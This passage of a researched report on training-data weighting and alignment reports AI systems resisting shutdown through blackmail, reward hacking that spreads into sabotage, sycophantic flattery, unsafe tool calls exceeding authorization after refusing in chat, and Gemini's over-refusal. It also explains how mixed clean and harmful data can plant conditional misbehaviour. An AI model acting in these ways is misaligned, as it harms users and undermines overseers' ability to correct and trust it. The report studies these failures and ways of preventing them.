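A model that picked actions at random would choose the misaligned one half the time. The unmodified model's 45% may therefore mean that it often couldn't tell which action an AI would take, rather than that it leaned toward harm. The 51% for the model with bad examples throughout is also consistent with guessing. The clearest evidence that documents can shift a model in either direction is the results far from 50%, such as 74% and 1%.

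The misaligned option is also easy to recognize. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A good score shows that a model can identify how a well-behaved AI would answer and gives that answer when asked. In a real task, nobody presents the two options side by side, and the opportunity to do harm may appear only after hours of ordinary work. Tice and colleagues say their models weren't capable enough for long tasks with tools, so they measured inclinations rather than actions.

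The held-out scenarios were also a mild shift from training. They came from a different source, but the same model wrote them in the same format about similar risks. The effects were weaker on tests less like the training documents. The good examples barely changed the models' scores on five broad personality traits. They also didn't protect the models from later training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which made all four main models misbehave on unrelated questions.

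Tice and colleagues tried adding novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both kinds of fiction did much worse than documents about the high-stakes choices in the test. Much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and a small model may not be able to generalize from kindness in a story to a decision about shutdown. But the more successful documents also resembled the test more closely, which alone could explain the difference.

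OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments with the same kind of documents in a reasoning model similar to o4-mini. It notes that the earlier work hadn't tested whether the method scales to frontier models, whether its effects survive the training that teaches models to reason, or how it affects realistic agent tasks.

### Examples that explain the conduct

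Anthropic tested more directly how far good examples carry over. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the models seem to have fallen back on what they learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave in dramatic stories. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

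Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data that closely resembled the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI with a strong goal turned down an unethical way to achieve it. Training on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15% across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the AI still refused to act unethically, but now it usually explained its ethical reasons. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

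About 3 million tokens of data that didn't resemble the test matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts. In the smaller dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The AI has no tools, and its own survival isn't at stake.

On a separate automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehavior, training on test-like transcripts didn't reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. The test-like data therefore produced brittle behavior and made the original test less useful, since a low score no longer indicated good behavior in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations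 far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

The quality of the advice mattered at least as much as its topic. In the last step of producing the dataset, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the misaligned rate was 19% instead of 1%. Both datasets used the same prompts, so a developer who only counted examples or adjusted their weights would have missed the most important difference between them.

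Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Fiction produced poor results in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. The difference might be because Anthropic used more capable models, or because its stories often narrated the character's reasons for acting. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what such stories need to contain.

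The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That training also aimed to prevent harm, so it's unclear whether the benefit would survive training that rewards something else. The result fits the suggestion that the effects of good examples last better when later safety training has similar aims.

Explanations help partly because the same conduct can follow from very different values, so examples of conduct alone may not determine which value a model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with models that learned to prefer cream cheese to Brie. One model was first trained on documents that explained such preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. Both were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the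 first model preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

Li and colleagues then tried the same approach on safety, with documents that explained why an AI shouldn't put its own survival first. They followed these with single-turn conversations that demonstrated good behavior, and tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. The rate of misaligned behavior fell from 68% to 5% for one open model and from 54% to 7% for another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone lowered the rate nearly as much. Conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents left it at 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, the second model matched the combined method, so the documents may matter most when demonstrations are scarce.

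More detailed rules also helped, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. The first model did this 20% of the time with bare rules. Adding more specific rules reduced the rate to 12%, and adding explanations of the same total length reduced it to 2%.

Separate audits are stronger evidence than the test a developer trained on, but they can also miss serious problems. Anthropic reported in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits hadn't warned of misalignment as severe as what it later found. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests.

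### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

Safety training in chat can improve a model's chat behavior without fixing its behavior as an agent. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about reward hacks, which are ways to score well on a task by exploiting how it is graded, and trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage.

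The researchers then applied standard safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well on tests that resembled chat but remained misaligned in agent tasks, so testing it only in chat would have missed the problem. Using more varied prompts in the safety training was one of the measures that reduced the misalignment.

Kutasov and colleagues found that even superficial variety can help. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to chat-based safety exercises without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation. Mixing these exercises with the original ones still produced a small but significant increase in how quickly behavior on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios improved during training. One possible reason is that the model stopped associating safety rules only with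 prompts that lacked tools.

The gap also appears in ordinary harmful requests. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first in plain chat and then with tools that could, for instance, change a student's grade or send a wire transfer. Fixed rules checked each tool call for violations such as a missing authorization. The third column shows how often a model made an unsafe call after refusing the matching request in chat, and the last two columns break this down by system prompt.

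| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused in chat, unsafe with tools | With a neutral prompt | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to carry out a request it had refused. A model's refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor predictor of how it will act. Low rates in the third column can also be misleading. Command R looked safe largely because it rarely used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

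The requests also differed in wording, because the versions with tools mentioned specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools themselves. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented some unsafe tool calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all, so the weaker signal is only part of the explanation.

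More capable models have shown a related gap. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and all six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized. The study scored only the final written reply, so in some cases the model may have retrieved private records, read them and then declined to share them. That is less serious than completing the whole request, but the model still accessed the records.

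Changing the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. So if a developer measures the effect of new training data under a single system prompt, a customer who writes a different prompt could get a very different result.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training can't solve this problem. In the paper's account, an action is harmful when the agent uses more authority than the user granted, and the model can't see that mismatch in the text. Suppose two employees ask an agent to export a customer list, and only one has permission. If the prompt doesn't include their permissions, the inputs are identical but the right actions differ, so no weighting of the training examples can teach the model to tell the two requests apart. The paper recommends giving agents only the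 access they need and enforcing the limits outside the model.

That argument is convincing for permissions but doesn't cover every kind of harm. Blackmail is wrong whatever access the agent has, and the model can recognize it from the text, which may be why training reduced it so much. External limits also don't change the model's inclinations. In tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, they reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls as often as before. Developers probably need both training and external limits, especially for agents with broad access.

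### Clean data that makes bad behavior conditional

If some training data teaches bad behavior, developers can dilute it with good examples or train on good examples afterward. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that both methods can produce a model that behaves well on standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Even on those prompts, the methods generally made misbehavior less frequent. The same pattern appeared in the model that behaved well in chat but badly in agent tasks after Anthropic's chat-style safety training.

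Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can sometimes help produce bad behavior, not just hide it. Harmful examples that had little effect alone produced conditional bad behavior once the researchers added similar clean examples. They propose that the harmful examples share both a task and a distinguishing cue, so the data doesn't show which of the two goes with the behavior. Clean examples of the same task without the cue show that the cue does, and the model learns to tie the behavior to it.

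Matched harmless examples help against over-refusal because they provide the same kind of contrast. In both cases, the model learns to depend on whatever separates the two sets of examples. The outcome is good if that difference is harmful intent, but bad if it is an accidental feature of the data source, such as a template that only one source uses.

Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with small language models and harmful data they had constructed themselves, so it isn't known how often this happens in ordinary training. They suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal each example's source before mixing datasets, but haven't tested whether this works. Their results show that a developer can't always judge a dataset by training a model on it alone, because its effect may depend on what else is in the mixture. Tests of the final model should therefore include prompts that resemble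 each source of training data, even sources that looked harmless when used alone.

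## Reweighting in deployed products

Deployed products reveal failures that experiments miss, because millions of people use them in ways no developer planned for. But they are much weaker evidence about what causes those failures, since developers usually change several parts of training between releases, along with filters and system prompts, and publish little about any of these changes.

### Correcting the side effects of a filter

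The clearest documented case of reweighting in a product is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. In 2022, OpenAI explained that it had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data, which contained hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the filters to catch nearly all such images, even if they also caught many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the data.

OpenAI checked the effect by training two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men and that the filters might be biased.

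Those cuts seem too small to explain the change in the images. If women made up 20% of the CEOs in the data, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would lower women's share only to about 19%. Either the filters removed far more of the relevant images than the captions suggest, or the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

OpenAI then reweighted the filtered data to resemble the unfiltered data. It used the classifier-based importance weights described earlier, with the filtered data as the source and the unfiltered data as the target:

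$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}.$$

OpenAI's example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos. A filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog, so each remaining dog should count twice as much as each remaining cat. An ideal classifier that recognizes only the kind of animal would give dogs a 60% chance of being from the unfiltered data and cats a 43% chance. The formula then gives dogs a weight of 1.5 and cats a weight of 0.75, which is the same two-to-one ratio.

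The classifier had to be weak for the reweighting to work. Every image that passed the filters is in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned the filters' exact rule would give all of them the same weight, about 0.95, and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on features from a small version of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It could recognize broad categories that had lost many images, but it couldn't predict whether the filters would remove a particular image. Overlap holds for these categories, though not for the removed images themselves, so the remaining images of women can stand in for those the filters removed.

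With the weights, the reductions for the two words became 1% and –1%, so one word was slightly more common than before filtering. It isn't clear which one, because OpenAI lists the words in a different order the second time. The weights came from the images alone, so the caption counts are a partly independent check. But the counts describe the weighted dataset, not the images the model generates. For generated images, OpenAI reports only that fine-tuning the filtered GLIDE model with the weights brought it much closer to the unfiltered model on the examples where OpenAI had already found bias. It gives no counts and no results for new prompts.

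The reweighting also aimed to match the unfiltered data, not DALL·E 2's users. Even with a perfect correction, the model would still generate images of mostly male CEOs, because the model trained on unfiltered data did. OpenAI treated bias in the original data as a separate and harder problem.

For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualization (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). The card says this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, but it gives no figures for either effect. Keeping harmless images is more direct than removing them and giving extra weight to similar ones that remain, and it avoids the loss of precision that comes with unequal weights.

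### Diversity in the wrong places

By default, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI addressed this outside the image model by having ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to describe a wider range of people. The system card acknowledges that the resulting mix may not match the population of any specific culture or region.

OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. Changing ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and having a second model rewrite the prompts again raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because of trade-offs that included speed. Early versions sometimes overdid the rewriting, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to nonhuman things.

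Google had a more public failure in February 2024, three weeks after it added image generation to its Gemini app. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. That made sense for a request such as "football players", but the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as a white veterinarian with a dog or people in a particular historical setting. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

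Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, doesn't say what "tuned" involved. Google may have changed the training data, rewarded varied images, or rewritten prompts as OpenAI did. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about data weights, though it is good evidence that a correction for vague requests can fail on specific ones. Whatever the method, the right mix of people depends on the request, so tests of a correction should include requests that call for no change, just as tests of safety training need harmless requests.

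### User ratings and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the behavior was unacceptable and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

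OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

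For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher weighted total as long as the main signal has more than two-thirds of the weight. If that share starts at 80%, cutting it by 8 points leaves the honest answer ahead, but a second 8-point cut lowers it to 64% and puts the flattering answer ahead. These weights apply to reward signals rather than training examples, but the effect on learning is similar.

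Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial was also poorly suited to catching this because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the update rewarded, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well in both training and the trial.

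OpenAI said afterward that it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics looked good, and give long-term satisfaction more weight in user feedback. It didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's unknown how much the new signal contributed.

### A reward that spread beyond its setting

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a cause much more fully, for its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was most common in responses to users who had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

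In 76.2% of the datasets the researchers checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality favored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same training tasks without those words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for that personality. But as the words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers to prompts that didn't ask for it. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later training, which probably reinforced the pattern.

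OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered out training data that mentioned the creatures. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the habit reappeared in that model even though OpenAI never offered the personality with it.

Goblins are harmless, but a habit of agreeing with users, if rewarded in one setting, could presumably spread to other settings in the same way. Checking only the answers in the intended setting would miss this spread. The investigation relied on reward scores and on answers from different stages of training, which outsiders can rarely access.

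### Political balance from one release to the next

Several companies have tried to make their chatbots more politically balanced, and some have published measurements. US developers also have a commercial reason to do so, because in July 2025 President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 prompts, ranging from neutral questions to emotionally charged ones with a left or right slant. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI doesn't say which change in training caused this, and GPT-5 graded the responses. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political,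 up to 1% of those could be biased.

An outside test found a similar improvement, but it didn't last. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about topics associated with the left and the right, such as gun control and the Second Amendment. They scored whether the two answers were framed similarly and whether each was helpful.

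| Model | Similar framing | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 | 42.6% | 86.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

GPT-5.2 lost most of GPT-5's gain, mainly because its answers were less helpful. An average score can therefore fall because a model hedges or refuses more, even if its framing changes much less.

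Phan and colleagues also retrained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. For half, they rewarded helpful answers to political requests; for the other half, the reward was balance multiplied by helpfulness, much like OpenAI's reward for safe completions. The model's average score rose from 36.3% to 78.3% on the main test and from 82% to 98% on a public test with quite different prompts. Because the researchers knew exactly what had changed, this is much better evidence of causation than a comparison of two products. However, the prompts were single messages, and the main test covered mostly US and other Western politics.

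Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a public test that used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides evenly in 95% of cases, compared with 89% for GPT-5. However, Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt and GPT-5 without one. Anthropic explains elsewhere that it trains Claude to be balanced and then adds neutrality instructions to every conversation on its website, so Claude's score combines the effects of the training and the instructions. When Phan and colleagues tested those instructions separately, Claude's framing became more even but its answers became less helpful, so the average was almost unchanged.

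An average can also hide a change that affects only some users. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used the same scripted conversations about abortion to test Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Answers ranged from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), with refusals counted as 5. The average barely moved, from 5.10 to 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position, its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. Both versions gave conservative users conservative answers. Timoneda notes that the data don't explain why Grok's behavior changed, and that the comparison was possible only because the earlier conversations had been saved.

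Results also depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that a *Washington Post* investigation found GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues, in which GPT produced mostly neutral texts and Grok was the outlier. A developer could retrain a model to improve its results on one of these tests but not the other.

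Most such tests also start with no information about the user, unlike many real conversations. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) asked 160 Americans to put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections, with memory switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The preliminary analysis found almost no explicit voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. Tests that use a new account can't detect this small effect.
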